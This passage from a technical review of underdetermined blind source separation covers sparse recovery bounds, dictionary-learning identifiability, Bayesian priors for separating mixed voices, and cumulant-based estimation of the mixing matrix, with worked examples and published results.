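They are equally sparse, but the last one is completely wrong. ℓ1 minimization returns the first because the median of 1.02, 0.99 and 0 is 0.99. Li and colleagues cite this robustness as a reason to prefer the ℓ1 criterion over counting nonzero entries.

The remedy is to stop requiring an exact fit. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, show that recovery is stable if the sources are sparse enough and the matrix has a favorable structure. The restricted isometry property explains why. Suppose the noise has length at most ε, and we accept any K-sparse s′ for which As′ is within ε of x. The true s meets this condition too, so As and As′ are at most 2ε apart, and therefore

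‖s − s′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

With unit-length columns, the running example has δ = 0.71, so the error is at most 3.7ε for one active voice. If two columns are nearly collinear, δ is close to 1 and the bound is too large to be useful.

In Wu and Verdú's setting of many sources and random Gaussian matrices, noise does not change the threshold. If M/N is greater than ρ and the discrete part of the distribution has finite entropy, the mean squared error of the best estimate is at most a constant times the noise variance. The constant is large near the threshold. For ρ = 0.1 and M/N = 0.4, with weights scaled so that each recording has unit variance, the error under weak noise is about a third of the noise variance for the best estimate and 4.6 times the noise variance for ℓ1 minimization. The figure for the best estimate comes from a statistical physics method that had not been proved in general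 when Wu and Verdú wrote.

### When sparsity determines the matrix as well

So far we have assumed that A is known, but sparsity can determine both A and the sources. In this literature, the matrix A is usually called the dictionary and the vector s the code.

Suppose only one voice in the running example speaks at a time. All observations then lie on three lines through the origin. Any three-column matrix that also explains each observation by a single active source must have one column along each line, so it equals A up to the order and scale of its columns. Once we know the columns, an observation's position on its line gives the value of the active source.

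*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) extends this to any K. Suppose the spark of A is greater than 2K and the data include enough K-sparse source vectors. If another matrix B with N columns also reproduces the data with K-sparse codes, then B and its codes match A and s up to order and scale. B need not meet the spark condition.

The proof compares subspaces instead of lines. Observations with the same K active sources span the same subspace as the corresponding K columns. If there are enough of these observations, at least K of them must also share an active set in the rival model, so K of the rival model's columns span the same subspace. For example, when K = 2, the subspace spanned by a₁ and a₂ intersects the subspace spanned by a₁ and a₃ only in the line spanned by a₁. Intersecting subspaces in this way reduces the problem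 to K = 1.

K + 1 observations with random amplitudes for each possible set of K active sources are enough. That is 570 observations for 20 sources with two active, and about 450 million for 100 sources with five active. Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning succeeds with far fewer observations in experiments, so their numbers are sufficient but probably not necessary. They leave open whether a learning algorithm will find the solution. An algorithm that reproduces the data with K-sparse codes has the right answer, but it may get stuck before it does so.

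Their theorem also explains an earlier finding about photographs. Researchers compressed small image patches with a random matrix and learned a sparse dictionary from the compressed data. The dictionary's columns looked like noise, but correlating its codes with the original patches produced the same striped, edge-like patterns that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed images, so the compression had preserved the codes.

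K can again go up to M − 1, with exceptions of measure zero. *Sparse component analysis and blind source separation of underdetermined mixtures* (Georgiev, Theis and Cichocki, 2005) gives the identifiability conditions for this case. As Theis and colleagues state them, every M×M submatrix of A must be invertible and every combination of active sources must occur often enough.

Theis and colleagues tested this on four sources and three sensors, with two sources active at a time and 1,000 observations. For each observation, their algorithm adds a vote to every plane through the origin that contains it. The six true planes received the most votes, and each column of A lies where three of them meet. The recovered sources had signal-to-noise ratios of 36 to 38 decibels, which fell to about 20 decibels when 1% noise was added to the mixtures. When 80% of the observations were replaced with random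 outliers, the error in the estimated matrix was as small as before.

Finding the matrix requires weaker restrictions than finding the sources. Georgiev and Cichocki prove that the data determine A and the number of sources if each source is active alone at least twice and no observation with several active sources is collinear with another observation. Any number of sources may be active in the other observations. If each voice in the running example is active independently with probability 0.1, each speaks alone in 8.1% of observations. A hundred observations will usually be enough to find all three columns exactly, but the observations in which two or three voices overlap remain ambiguous.

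These theorems do not assume independence. The amplitudes of sources active at the same time may be correlated, and some combinations of active sources may be much more common than others, as long as every combination occurs. A strict limit on K rules out independence, because independent sources that are each active some of the time will sometimes all be active together. Theis and colleagues observe that methods that assume both independence and sparsity can relax the limit, but then cannot guarantee recovery of the sources.

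Independence helps identify the mixing matrix when the activity of the sources varies too little for sparsity to do so. Suppose two voices in a larger mixture are never silent. Replacing their columns a₁ and a₂ with a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ then fits the data equally well, and the new codes are almost always just as sparse. Sparsity therefore determines only the plane that the two columns span. But if all the sources are independent and none is Gaussian, the distribution of x determines both columns.

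## What does a source prior add when exact recovery fails?

If several source vectors fit an observation, a source prior can make some of them more probable than others. Bayes' rule combines the prior p(s) with the observation to give the posterior p(s|x), the distribution of the sources once we have seen x. Without noise, the posterior is the prior restricted to the solutions of x = As and rescaled so that the total probability is one. In the running example, with independent sources, each point t on the line of solutions has the density

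p(t|x) = p₁(x₁ − t) p₂(x₂ − t) p₃(t) / p(x),

where p(x) is the integral of the numerator over t. If each recording also contains independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², then

p(s|x) ∝ p(s) exp(−‖x − As‖²/(2σ²)),

and source vectors close to the line become possible too. The exponential factor depends on s only through As, so it is the same all along the line. Any difference in probability between two exact solutions therefore comes entirely from the prior.

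### The observation (1,2)

Suppose that exactly two of the three voices are active at any time, that the three possible pairs are equally likely, and that the amplitudes are independent standard normal variables. With two microphones, two active voices are one too many for exact recovery, and each pair explains the observation x = (1,2) in its own way:

- the first and second voices, with s = (1,2,0)
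- the first and third voices, with s = (−1,0,2)
- the second and third voices, with s = (0,1,1).

We compare the pairs by the density of x under each one, which is the product of the two amplitude densities divided by the area of the parallelogram that the two columns span. In the running example all three areas are one, so the probability of each candidate is proportional to exp(−½(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)). The sums of squares are 5, 5 and 2, which gives weights of 0.082, 0.082 and 0.368. Dividing by their total gives probabilities of about 15%, 15% and 69%.

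Someone who always answers (0,1,1) when x = (1,2) will therefore be wrong almost a third of the time, even with a perfect prior and a perfectly known mixing matrix A. With a different amplitude prior, the same observation gives different probabilities:

| Distribution of active amplitudes | (1,2,0) | (−1,0,2) | (0,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 15% | 15% | 69% |
| Laplace, variance 1 | 16% | 16% | 67% |
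| Uniform, mean 0, variance 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Normal, variance 4 | 29% | 29% | 42% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 27% | 0% | 73% |
| Normal around 2 or −2, variance 1 each | 38% | 38% | 24% |

The first three distributions have the same mean and variance, but the uniform one makes a probable answer certain because it never produces an amplitude of 2. The ranking reverses in the last row because an amplitude of 2 is more common there than an amplitude of 1.

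If the voices are instead independent, each active with probability 0.1, and the amplitudes are standard normal, the three candidates have probabilities of 15%, 15% and 66%. The remaining 4% belongs to the case where all three voices are active, and it is spread over the whole line.

### Maximum, mean and spread

A posterior is a distribution, but most applications need a single estimate, usually either the posterior's maximum (the most probable source vector) or its mean. These can differ greatly. If each of the binary voices from before speaks half of the time, (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) are equally probable explanations of the observation (1,1). Choosing either one is right half of the time and gives an expected squared error of 1.5. The posterior mean, (½,½,½), halves that error to 0.75 but is never right, since no voice has the value ½.

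The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error. Without noise, it also fits the observation exactly, because an average of solutions to a linear system is also a solution. But it may not resemble any source vector that could have occurred.

The spread of the posterior measures how far the true sources are likely to be from the estimate. For x = (1,2) with two active voices and standard normal amplitudes, the mean happens to equal the most probable candidate, (0,1,1), because the other two lie at equal distances on either side of it. Each source has a posterior standard deviation of 0.56, which can't be seen from the estimate alone.

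### Gaussian, Laplace and spike-and-slab priors

With a Gaussian prior of equal variance for every source, the posterior is Gaussian too, so its maximum and mean coincide. Without noise, both are the pseudoinverse estimate. With a Laplace prior, the maximum is the ℓ1 solution. In *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding*, Lewicki and Sejnowski compared the two priors on a short segment of speech fitted with 128 columns. The Gaussian prior required many more sizeable coefficients than the Laplace prior.

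A spike-and-slab prior gives each source a positive probability of being exactly zero (the spike) and a continuous distribution otherwise (the slab), as with the independent voices that are active with probability 0.1. Such a prior has no single density to maximize, so one usually picks the most probable set of active sources or computes the posterior mean.

At x = (1,2), all three priors give the estimate (0,1,1). The posterior standard deviation of each source is also nearly the same: 0.58 under a Gaussian prior and 0.60 under a Laplace prior, both with variance one, and 0.56 under a prior with two active voices whose amplitudes are standard normal. But the probability that the first voice is nearly silent, with s₁ within 0.1 of zero, is 14% under the Gaussian prior, 16% under the Laplace prior and 69% under the prior with two active voices.

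The Laplace prior is thus much less sparse than its posterior maximum suggests. The zeros in the ℓ1 solution come from the sharp corner of the density at zero, but the prior assigns no probability to exact zeros. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) likewise notes that, in regression, samples from a Laplace posterior are not sparse. *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors* (2014) calls the full Laplace posterior "a useless object" for sparse problems, although its maximum is a good estimator. According to the paper, priors that allow exact zeros give both a reasonable estimate and a meaningful spread.

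With noise, the Laplace prior also pulls estimates toward zero, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose one source with a column of length one produces the observation y, with noise of standard deviation 0.1. The posterior maximum lowers |y| by a fixed amount λ and returns zero if |y| is smaller than λ. To set an inactive source to zero 95% of the time, λ has to be about 0.2. The estimate of every active source then also shrinks by 0.2, twice the standard deviation of the noise. The table compares this estimate with the posterior means under a spike-and-slab prior with a 10% chance of a standard normal amplitude and a Gaussian prior with the same overall variance of 0.1.

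| Prior | Estimate | Exact zeros in the estimate | Exact zeros in posterior samples | y = 0.2 | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | mean | no | no | 0.18 | 0.91 |
| Laplace | maximum | yes | no | 0 | 0.80 |
| Spike-and-slab | mean | no | yes | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The spike-and-slab prior does better because the probability that the source is active depends on y. This probability is 7% at y = 0.2 and practically 100% at y = 1.

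*Bayesian l0-regularized Least Squares* (2017) shows that a spike-and-slab prior still shrinks large amplitudes excessively if its slab is a narrow Gaussian, much as a purely Gaussian prior does, while a Laplace slab makes it behave more like a Laplace prior. The spike-and-slab LASSO, reviewed in *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO* (2020), is a compromise whose density can still be maximized. It replaces the spike with a very narrow Laplace distribution and uses a wide one as the slab, so it shrinks small values strongly and large ones hardly at all.

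A spike-and-slab prior also favors the correct explanation of the noisy observation (1.02, 0.99), which the third voice produced alone but which three pairs of voices fit exactly. If the noise standard deviation is 0.02, each voice has a 10% chance of being active, and active amplitudes are standard normal, the third voice alone has a posterior probability of 98.5%. The first two voices together, an explanation that leaves out the third voice, have a probability of 0.3%.

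### How much accuracy does the prior add?

In the running example without noise, the pseudoinverse estimates s₃ as the mean of x₁, x₂ and 0, and ℓ1 minimization estimates it as their median. Subtracting the true s₃ from each of these numbers leaves s₁, s₂ and −s₃, so the error in s₃ is the mean of s₁, s₂ and −s₃ for the pseudoinverse and their median for ℓ1 minimization. The errors in s₁ and s₂ have the same size as the error in s₃, because all solutions lie on a line along which the three sources change by amounts of equal size.

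If the sources are independent Laplace variables with equal variance, ℓ1 minimization has a mean squared error of 31.9% of each source's variance, just under the pseudoinverse's 33.3%. The posterior mean has the lowest mean squared error of any estimate, and its error is still about 29%. Knowing the exact shape of the source distributions therefore reduces the error only slightly when they are Laplace.

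If each source is active with probability 0.1 and has normal amplitudes, the error of ℓ1 minimization falls to 5.4%, while that of the pseudoinverse stays at one third. The corresponding signal-to-noise ratios are 12.7 and 4.8 decibels. ℓ1 minimization recovers the sources exactly when the median of s₁, s₂ and −s₃ is zero. This happens whenever at most one source is active, and also when two are active and their entries among s₁, s₂ and −s₃ have opposite signs. The prior is valuable here because the sources are very sparse, and sources that are merely non-Gaussian may not be.

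### Which assumptions can the data check?

The identifiability theorem for A requires the sources to be independent and non-Gaussian, but it does not require their exact distributions to be known. For mixtures with as many sensors as sources, Eriksson proposed a separation method that uses characteristic functions and does not model the source distributions. Methods that assume a distribution shape can be sensitive to that choice, and in simulations by Eriksson and co-workers, some standard methods performed poorly on sources with skewed distributions. This sensitivity is a weakness of particular algorithms, whereas the posterior depends on the source distributions by definition.

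When the recordings determine the source distributions, as they usually do in the running example, someone who assumes the wrong shapes can discover the mistake. With a fourth voice, this can become impossible. The two earlier models with the extra column (1,−1) produce the same recordings although the Gaussian parts belong to different sources, so no recording can be used to tell which model is right. If their Laplace variables have variance one, the best linear estimate of the first source is x₁/5 in one model and 3x₁/5 in the other. The posterior means also differ, because the average of s₁x₁ is 1 in one model and 3 in the other.

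Independence is an even more important assumption. For each x, we can choose any distribution over the solutions of x = As. If we then draw x from its true distribution and s from the distribution chosen for that x, the resulting model reproduces the distribution of the recordings exactly, and its posterior over the sources is whatever we chose. Only assumptions about the joint distribution of the sources, such as independence, can rule out such models.

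If the binary voices are independent, the source vectors (1,1,0) and (0,0,1) each have probability ⅛. In another model, (1,1,0) has probability ¼, (0,0,1) has probability 0, and all other probabilities stay the same. The distribution of x does not change, because both source vectors produce (1,1). But the posterior probability that the first two voices produced this observation rises from 50% to 100%.

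### Testing the spread on simulated brains

If researchers cannot fully check a posterior against recordings, they can test it on simulations with known sources. *Uncertainty calibration in Bayesian M/EEG source imaging* (Huseynov, Orabe and colleagues, 2026) does this for brain imaging, where the mixing matrix comes from a model of the head. The simulations had 204 sensors and 1,284 brain locations with two source components each, and five locations were active by default. The paper tests whether regions that should contain the true source with, for example, 95% posterior probability contain it 95% of the time.

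A Gaussian prior with one common variance produced regions that were far too conservative. In the median run, their actual coverage differed from the stated probability by 28.5 percentage points, averaged over probability levels. A sparse method that learns a separate variance for each location had coverage closer to the stated probability, located the sources more accurately and had a smaller spread.

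The sparse method reduces the variance of most locations to zero, so the posterior would put all its probability on those locations being silent. To address this problem, Huseynov and colleagues spread each remaining source over neighboring locations.

They corrected both methods by adjusting the stated probabilities to match the coverage in separate simulations. When these simulations had the same head model, noise level and number of active sources as the test, the average deviation fell to about 3 percentage points for both methods. When the simulations used other heads and a range of conditions, the correction was less reliable and sometimes made the regions too small.

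Huseynov and colleagues point out that good average coverage can also hide errors at the active sources. They explain this with a single source that has a Gaussian prior. If the prior and the noise both have variance one, the posterior mean is half of the observation. An interval with 95% posterior probability then contains the true value 99.4% of the time when the source is silent, but only 41% of the time when its value is 3. If almost all sources are silent, average coverage is high even though the strong sources, usually the ones of interest, often lie outside their intervals.

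On real recordings of a person listening to tones, both methods found the expected activity in the auditory areas. The Gaussian method's intervals included zero throughout the response, whereas the sparse method's excluded it around parts of the peak. The true source values are unknown, so the actual coverage of either set of intervals is too.

### Three voices from two mixtures

Lewicki and Sejnowski were among the first to use a sparse prior for mixtures with more sources than sensors. In *Learning Overcomplete Representations* (2000), they treat the columns of A as parameters of a probability model, learn them from the data and then infer the sources by Bayes' rule. Their earlier conference paper tested the approach on two-dimensional mixtures of three and four exponentially distributed sources. After at most 30 rounds of learning, the columns' directions matched the true ones, but their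 lengths were less accurate. Lewicki and Sejnowski warn that "true separation will be limited", because projecting the sources onto fewer dimensions loses information.

In 1999, Te-Won Lee, Lewicki and colleagues applied the method to sound. They learned the mixing matrix from two mixtures of three speech signals, then inferred the signals with a sparse prior. They reported good separation, and similar results for two voices and a piece of music. Speech suits this approach because it contains many pauses and quiet moments, so different voices are often loud at different times.

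Transforming the recordings can make the sources even sparser. *Blind Audio Source Separation*, a demonstration by the French computer science institute IRIT, uses a short-time cosine transform, which splits the sound into brief segments and describes each by its frequencies. Two simultaneous voices may still contain different frequencies. The demonstration mixes three sources into two recordings, with noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 16 decibels, and estimates both the sources and the matrix.

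It does so by Gibbs sampling, which draws random samples from a posterior by updating one unknown at a time while holding the others fixed. Lewicki and Sejnowski instead approximate the posterior by a single Gaussian around its maximum when they learn A. Unlike a single Gaussian, samples can represent three separate candidates like those for x = (1,2), provided the sampler moves between them.

### Sampling with learned priors

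Recent methods learn their priors from examples of the sources. In *Bayesian Signal Separation via Plug-and-Play Diffusion-Within-Gibbs Sampling*, Zhang, Guo and Eldar (2025) train a separate diffusion model for each source. This is a neural network that learns to remove noise from examples and can thereby generate new ones. Their method uses Gibbs sampling to separate a noisy sum of several signals. It subtracts the current guesses for all but one source from the recording, which leaves that source plus Gaussian noise. The source's diffusion model then draws a possible clean signal from this remainder, which is the task it was trained for. The method repeats this for each of the other sources in turn.

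Zhang and colleagues prove that the samples eventually follow the exact posterior if the diffusion models are perfect, the noise is Gaussian and every prior density is positive everywhere. An exactly sparse prior does not meet the last condition, but adding a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to its values produces a prior that does.

This procedure requires noise. In the running example without noise, fixing s₂ and s₃ determines s₁, so a sampler that changes one source at a time never leaves its starting point. With very little noise, it moves slowly. *Bayesian Signal Component Decomposition via Diffusion-within-Gibbs Sampling* (Zhang, Guo and Eldar, 2026), the longer version of their work, recommends starting with an artificially high noise level and gradually reducing it, which sped up convergence considerably in its experiments.

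They tested the method on heartbeat signals hidden under the much stronger signal of a moving body. Each recording has 1,000 values, from which the method has to infer 1,000 values of the heartbeat and 1,000 of the motion. In the easiest condition, the motion had about 100 times the power of the heartbeat, and the squared error was 4% of the heartbeat's power. In the hardest, with about 10,000 times the power and strong noise, the error was 48%, compared with 74% for the best competing method.

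Recovery depended on the quality of the prior. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the learned motion prior with a simple preference for smooth signals, the error in the hardest condition rose from 48% to 66%. In another experiment, they recovered four small images from a single noisy sum of their transformed versions. Two of the images showed consecutive digits, such as 3 and 4. Treating these two images as independent raised the error for one of them from 19% to 28%.

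Examples of the separate sources are not always available. *A Data-Driven Prism* (2025) learns diffusion priors from mixtures alone by comparing sets of observations that contain different combinations of the sources. One set might contain only the first source and another both sources. The method samples all the sources jointly because Gibbs sampling would need too many rounds when their distributions are complex. *ArrayDPS* (2025) uses a diffusion prior for speech when the mixing is also unknown. As it gradually removes noise from its estimates of the voices, it repeatedly estimates how the room carries each voice to the microphones.

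### Features instead of sources

The need for a posterior comes from the assumption that independent sources produce the data. Teh, Welling and colleagues (2003), in *Energy-Based Models for Sparse Overcomplete Representations*, avoid it by reversing the direction of the model. They define features u_j = w_j·x, which are fixed weighted sums of the observation, and give x the probability density

p(x) = exp(−Σ_j E_j(u_j)) / Z,

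where each energy function E_j sets the cost of a feature value and Z makes the total probability one. Given x, every feature has exactly one value, so the posterior is a single point even if there are more features than dimensions. With as many features as dimensions, the model is the same as ordinary ICA without noise.

With more features than dimensions, the features cannot be independent. For example, the features u₁ = x₁, u₂ = x₂ and u₃ = x₁ + x₂ always satisfy u₃ = u₁ + u₂. One could generate data from such a model by drawing the three features independently and rejecting every draw that violates this equation. Teh and colleagues call the resulting dependence "rejecting-away".

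In the ICA model, by contrast, the sources are independent before we see x but dependent afterwards. If we learn that the third voice was louder, the first and second must have been quieter to produce the same recordings. Statisticians call this explaining away, and it is why inferring one source requires considering the others.

Teh and colleagues' features are easy to compute, but they are not estimates of the hidden sources. Teh and colleagues consider the ICA model clearly more appropriate for separating sounds, where there is good reason to believe that the sources are independent. For modeling the distribution of the data or finding useful structure in it, they see no reason to start with a preference for a model with hidden sources.

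## Can the matrix be estimated without estimating the sources?

Computing a posterior over the sources requires the mixing matrix A, which usually has to be estimated from the same recordings. De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso (2007), in *Fourth-Order Cumulant-Based Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures*, point out that A can be estimated without the source values, which avoids circularity. Although infinitely many combinations of source values can explain a single observation, the equations for A can outnumber its unknown entries, so we can find A first and deal with the sources later.

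Some methods estimate the mixing matrix A without ever computing a source value. Others alternate between estimating the sources s and improving A, or replace the sources with linear features of x.

### Cumulants of the recordings

The sum formula ψ_x(u) = Σ_j ψ_j(a_j·u) already contains everything we need. Differentiating it with respect to one entry of u multiplies the jth term by the corresponding entry of a_j. After d derivatives, the jth term contains a product of d entries of a_j and the dth derivative of ψ_j. Setting u = 0 and dividing by iᵈ gives

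κ_d(x) = Σ_j λ_j a_j^{⊗d}.

Here κ_d(x) is the dth cumulant of x, an array with d indices (a tensor), λ_j is the dth cumulant of source j, and a_j^{⊗d} is the array of all products of d entries of a_j. For d = 2 the formula gives the covariance matrix, Σ_j λ_j a_j a_jᵀ. We can estimate κ_d(x) from averages of products of the recordings, and then look for the vectors a_j that reproduce it.

A fourth-order cumulant of M recordings has M(M+1)(M+2)(M+3)/24 distinct entries, each of which gives one equation. With 15 sensors, that is 3,060 equations for the 450 unknown entries of a matrix with 30 columns. With two sensors, it is only five equations for the six unknown entries in the running example's three columns.

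### Three columns from two recordings

Suppose the three sources in the running example are exponential with mean one, so that their dth cumulant is (d−1)!. Only s₃ enters both recordings. The five fourth-order cumulants, from x₁ four times to x₂ four times, are therefore

12, 6, 6, 6, 12.

The columns (2,1), (1,2) and (1,−1) give the same five fourth-order cumulants if the sources are exponential with mean 1/√3. For example, the first of the five is (16 + 1 + 1) · ⅔ = 12. The covariances also match, so the second- and fourth-order cumulants together cannot determine these columns, although the whole distribution does.

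The fifth cumulants can. They are 24 times the numbers

c₀, …, c₅ = 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2.

We look for a polynomial G(a,b) = g₀a³ + g₁a²b + g₂ab² + g₃b³ that is zero at every column (a,b). Such a polynomial exists, because three directions can be the zeros of a cubic. Its coefficients must satisfy

g₀c_k + g₁c_{k+1} + g₂c_{k+2} + g₃c_{k+3} = 0 for k = 0, 1, 2,

since each source contributes a multiple of G(a_j) to the left-hand side. In numbers,

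2g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ = 0
g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ = 0
g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + 2g₃ = 0.

The only solution, up to a constant factor, is g₀ = g₃ = 0 and g₂ = −g₁, so G = ab(a − b). G is zero when b = 0, a = 0 or a = b, which gives the columns (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). James Joseph Sylvester devised a version of this calculation for polynomials in the nineteenth century.

If the sources have symmetric distributions, their fifth cumulants are zero, but the sixth cumulants lead to the same polynomial. In general, if we use cumulants of only one order, N sources and two sensors require order 2N − 1, or 2N for symmetric sources.

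### Rank-one matrices in a span

With more sensors, the fourth-order cumulant is often enough. FOOBI, an algorithm by De Lathauwer and colleagues, first arranges this cumulant as a matrix with one row and one column for each pair of recordings. If the matrices a_j a_jᵀ are linearly independent, the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues, reshaped into M×M matrices, span the same space as the a_j a_jᵀ. Wang and Seigal's identifiability criterion uses this same span.

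The eigenvectors are linear combinations of the a_j a_jᵀ, so the remaining task is to find the rank-one matrices in their span. FOOBI uses a formula that is zero exactly when a matrix has rank at most one. This reduces the search to solving a set of linear equations and then simultaneously diagonalizing several matrices. Each rank-one matrix then gives one column of the mixing matrix. The method fails in the running example because the span contains every symmetric 2×2 matrix.

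De Lathauwer and colleagues tested FOOBI on simulated radio signals with four sensors, five or six sources and 5,000 observations. FOOBI and a variant that allows more sources were equally accurate. BIRTH, an algorithm based on sixth-order cumulants, was less accurate than both and took about 40 times as long. It did better only when two columns of the mixing matrix were nearly collinear, because higher powers of similar vectors are easier to tell apart.

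Other averages can give the same span. If the sources are correlated over time, the covariance between the recordings at one moment and those τ moments later is Σ_j r_j(τ) a_j a_jᵀ, where r_j(τ) is the autocovariance of source j. De Lathauwer and Castaing (2006), in *Second-Order Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures*, used the covariances at twelve time lags to estimate matrices with four rows and five or six columns from 5,000 observations, with two-digit accuracy. Their sources were Gaussian, which would make A unidentifiable from independent observations, but each source had its own pattern over time.

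In *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019) weight each observation by exp(t·x) for some vector t and compute the covariance matrix of the weighted data, using neither time lags nor fourth-order cumulants. This matrix is again a weighted sum of the a_j a_jᵀ, with weights that depend on t, so computing it for enough choices of t gives the span of the a_j a_jᵀ.

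To find a column, the method solves a semidefinite program. It maximizes a linear function over the symmetric matrices in the span of the a_j a_jᵀ that have trace one and no negative eigenvalues. If the columns have unit length, each a_j a_jᵀ is a corner of this region, and a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner. The method repeats the search with other linear functions to find the remaining columns. The search can fail if the region has additional corners. Podosinnikova and colleagues conjecture that for random columns the program succeeds up to about M²/4 sources, where M is the number of sensors, and prove a weaker bound of roughly 2M log M. In tests with ten sensors and an exactly known span, performance began to deteriorate near 25 sources, the conjectured limit.

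Podosinnikova and colleagues' method was slightly more accurate than FOOBI with 15 sensors, 30 uniform sources and up to 210,000 observations. The larger difference is in the computing resources needed. Their method estimated a 49×150 matrix from 6.76 million image patches of 7×7 pixels in about two hours on a laptop. By their formulas, and ignoring constant factors, FOOBI would have to store about 130 billion numbers for this problem, while their method would store 3.6 million if it used ten weighted covariance matrices per source. They estimated only the matrix and left the source values to future work.

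Wang and Seigal consider the case where one of the N sources is Gaussian. The Gaussian source's fourth cumulant is zero, so decomposing κ₄(x) gives only the other N − 1 columns. They then find the missing column by fitting the covariance matrix with the known a_j a_jᵀ plus one unknown rank-one matrix. In tests with exact cumulants, six to nine sensors and 1,000 runs per size, the error was low up to the number of sources their theorem allows and increased beyond it. They also split 800,000 image patches into two halves and estimated a 49×114 matrix from each. The two estimates of the Gaussian source's column had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

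### Guessing the sources and updating the matrix

Sparse coding, by contrast, estimates the sources as well as A. It uses the same objective as ISTA, half the squared error plus λ times the total amplitude, but averages it over the observations and minimizes it over both A and the codes. For the current A, an algorithm such as ISTA finds the best guess ŝ for each observation. Sparse coding then reduces the squared error by adding to each column a_j a small multiple of the average of ŝ_j r, where r = x − Aŝ is the residual. It repeats both steps until A stops changing. The columns need a fixed length, because otherwise the algorithm could lower the penalty indefinitely by making the columns longer and the amplitudes smaller.

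A single best guess can bias the result even if the prior is correct. Suppose the sources in the running example are independent Laplace variables with mean absolute value one, the noise is very weak, and we start from the true A. Three cases matter for the first column, (1,0):

- If x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, the best guess uses the first two voices. The residual is λ(1,−1) or its negative, and ŝ₁r = λ|ŝ₁|(1,−1).
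- If they have the same sign and |x₁| is larger, the guess uses the first and third voices, and ŝ₁r = λ|ŝ₁|(1,0).
- If they have the same sign and |x₂| is larger, ŝ₁ is zero and nothing happens.

Integrating over the Laplace distributions shows that the first two cases each contribute ⅜ to the average of |ŝ₁|, so the average push on the column is λ(¾, −⅜). The horizontal part only makes the column longer, which the rescaling undoes. The vertical part tilts it away from the third column, so the algorithm moves away from the true matrix.

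It does so because a wrong matrix gives a better score. With the true matrix, the guesses have an average total amplitude of 2.25, less than the true sources' average of 3. Tilting the first column to the direction (1, −0.1) lowers the guesses' average to about 2.22.

Averaging over the posterior removes this bias. We replace ŝ_j r with the posterior average of s_j(x − As). If A is the true matrix and the posterior is exact, averaging this quantity over all observations gives the overall average of s_j e, where e is the noise. That average is zero because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the sources, so A does not change. Maximum likelihood works this way, and the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm uses the same posterior averages.

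In practice, the posterior is slow to compute. If each source's distribution is a mixture of three Gaussians, the posterior for ten sources has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 components. Ding, Gong and colleagues note in *Likelihood-Free Overcomplete ICA and Applications in Causal Discovery* (2019) that the usual approximations reduce accuracy and that EM converges very slowly when the noise is weak.

Using the best guess of the sources is less of a problem when they are very sparse. When only the first voice is active, the residual is parallel to that voice's column, so it doesn't tilt the estimate of the column. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that provably learns A from sparse sources if no two columns are too similar. It allows nearly as many active sources as the best sparse recovery algorithms can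 handle when A is known.

### Matching distributions

Ding and colleagues' own method estimates A without estimating s or computing a posterior. Like Arellano and Bonhomme's method, which does not estimate A, it mixes artificial source values and compares the results with the real observations. For each source, a small neural network turns Gaussian random numbers into artificial values. The method adjusts A and the networks together to bring the distribution of the artificial mixtures closer to that of the real observations.

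The table compares several methods on Laplace sources with different variances. It shows the mean squared error of each method's estimated matrix, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Treatment of the sources | M=2, N=4 | M=3, N=6 | M=4, N=8 | M=5, N=10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | artificial values | 0.0046 | 0.0060 | 0.0070 | 0.0059 |
| EM | posterior | 0.0182 | 0.0066 | 0.0121 | 0.0063 |
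| Mean-field ICA with Gaussian mixtures | approximate posterior | 0.0238 | 0.0092 | 0.0243 | 0.0104 |
| Reconstruction ICA | linear features | 0.0226 | 0.0154 | 0.0090 | 0.0075 |

The new method had the smallest error at every size, though its lead was narrow in two of the four columns. The algorithms were started from the true matrix plus large noise to keep them out of poor local optima, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well they would do from a random start.

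### Linear features and duplicate columns

Reconstruction ICA, in the last row of the table, does not infer the sources. It computes N features Wx with a fixed N×M matrix W, makes them as sparse as possible, and uses the rows of W as estimates of the columns of A. The features cannot equal the sources when N is greater than M, but the rows of W might still point in the same directions as the columns of A.

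If W were optimized only for sparsity, all its rows could converge to the same direction. With as many features as sensors, requiring the rows to be orthogonal prevents this, but more than M vectors in M dimensions cannot all be orthogonal. Reconstruction ICA instead adds the error of reconstructing x as WᵀWx to the objective. If the recordings are uncorrelated with unit variance and the rows have unit length, this error is smallest when WᵀW = (N/M)I.

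Livezey, Bujan and Sommer (2016), in *Learning overcomplete, low coherence dictionaries with linear inference*, prove that duplicates can meet this condition perfectly. For example, with M = 2 and N = 4, the rows

(1,0), (0,1), (1,0), (0,1)

give WᵀW = 2I, and so do four rows spaced 45° apart. The reconstruction error is the same for both, although two of the four features in the first set are redundant. The same happens whenever N is a multiple of M. Explaining away discourages such duplicates in sparse coding, because once one column accounts for a signal, an identical column has nothing left to explain.

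On 8×8 image patches with twice as many features as pixels, the reconstruction cost produced near-duplicate features. Livezey and colleagues proposed other costs that penalize small angles between features more strongly, and these prevented the duplicates.

But preventing duplicates did not always lead to the right matrix. In simulations with 32 sensors and 64 sources, 12 of them active at a time, all the methods recovered A well at their best settings. When there were too many sources, every method with linear features failed, while sparse coding still worked. Sparse coding also did better than the linear methods with 64 sources when only six were active. Livezey and colleagues conclude that linear inference can recover only moderately overcomplete matrices. So A can be estimated without source values, but a poor substitute for the sources can make the estimate inaccurate.

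### Causal effects with hidden common causes

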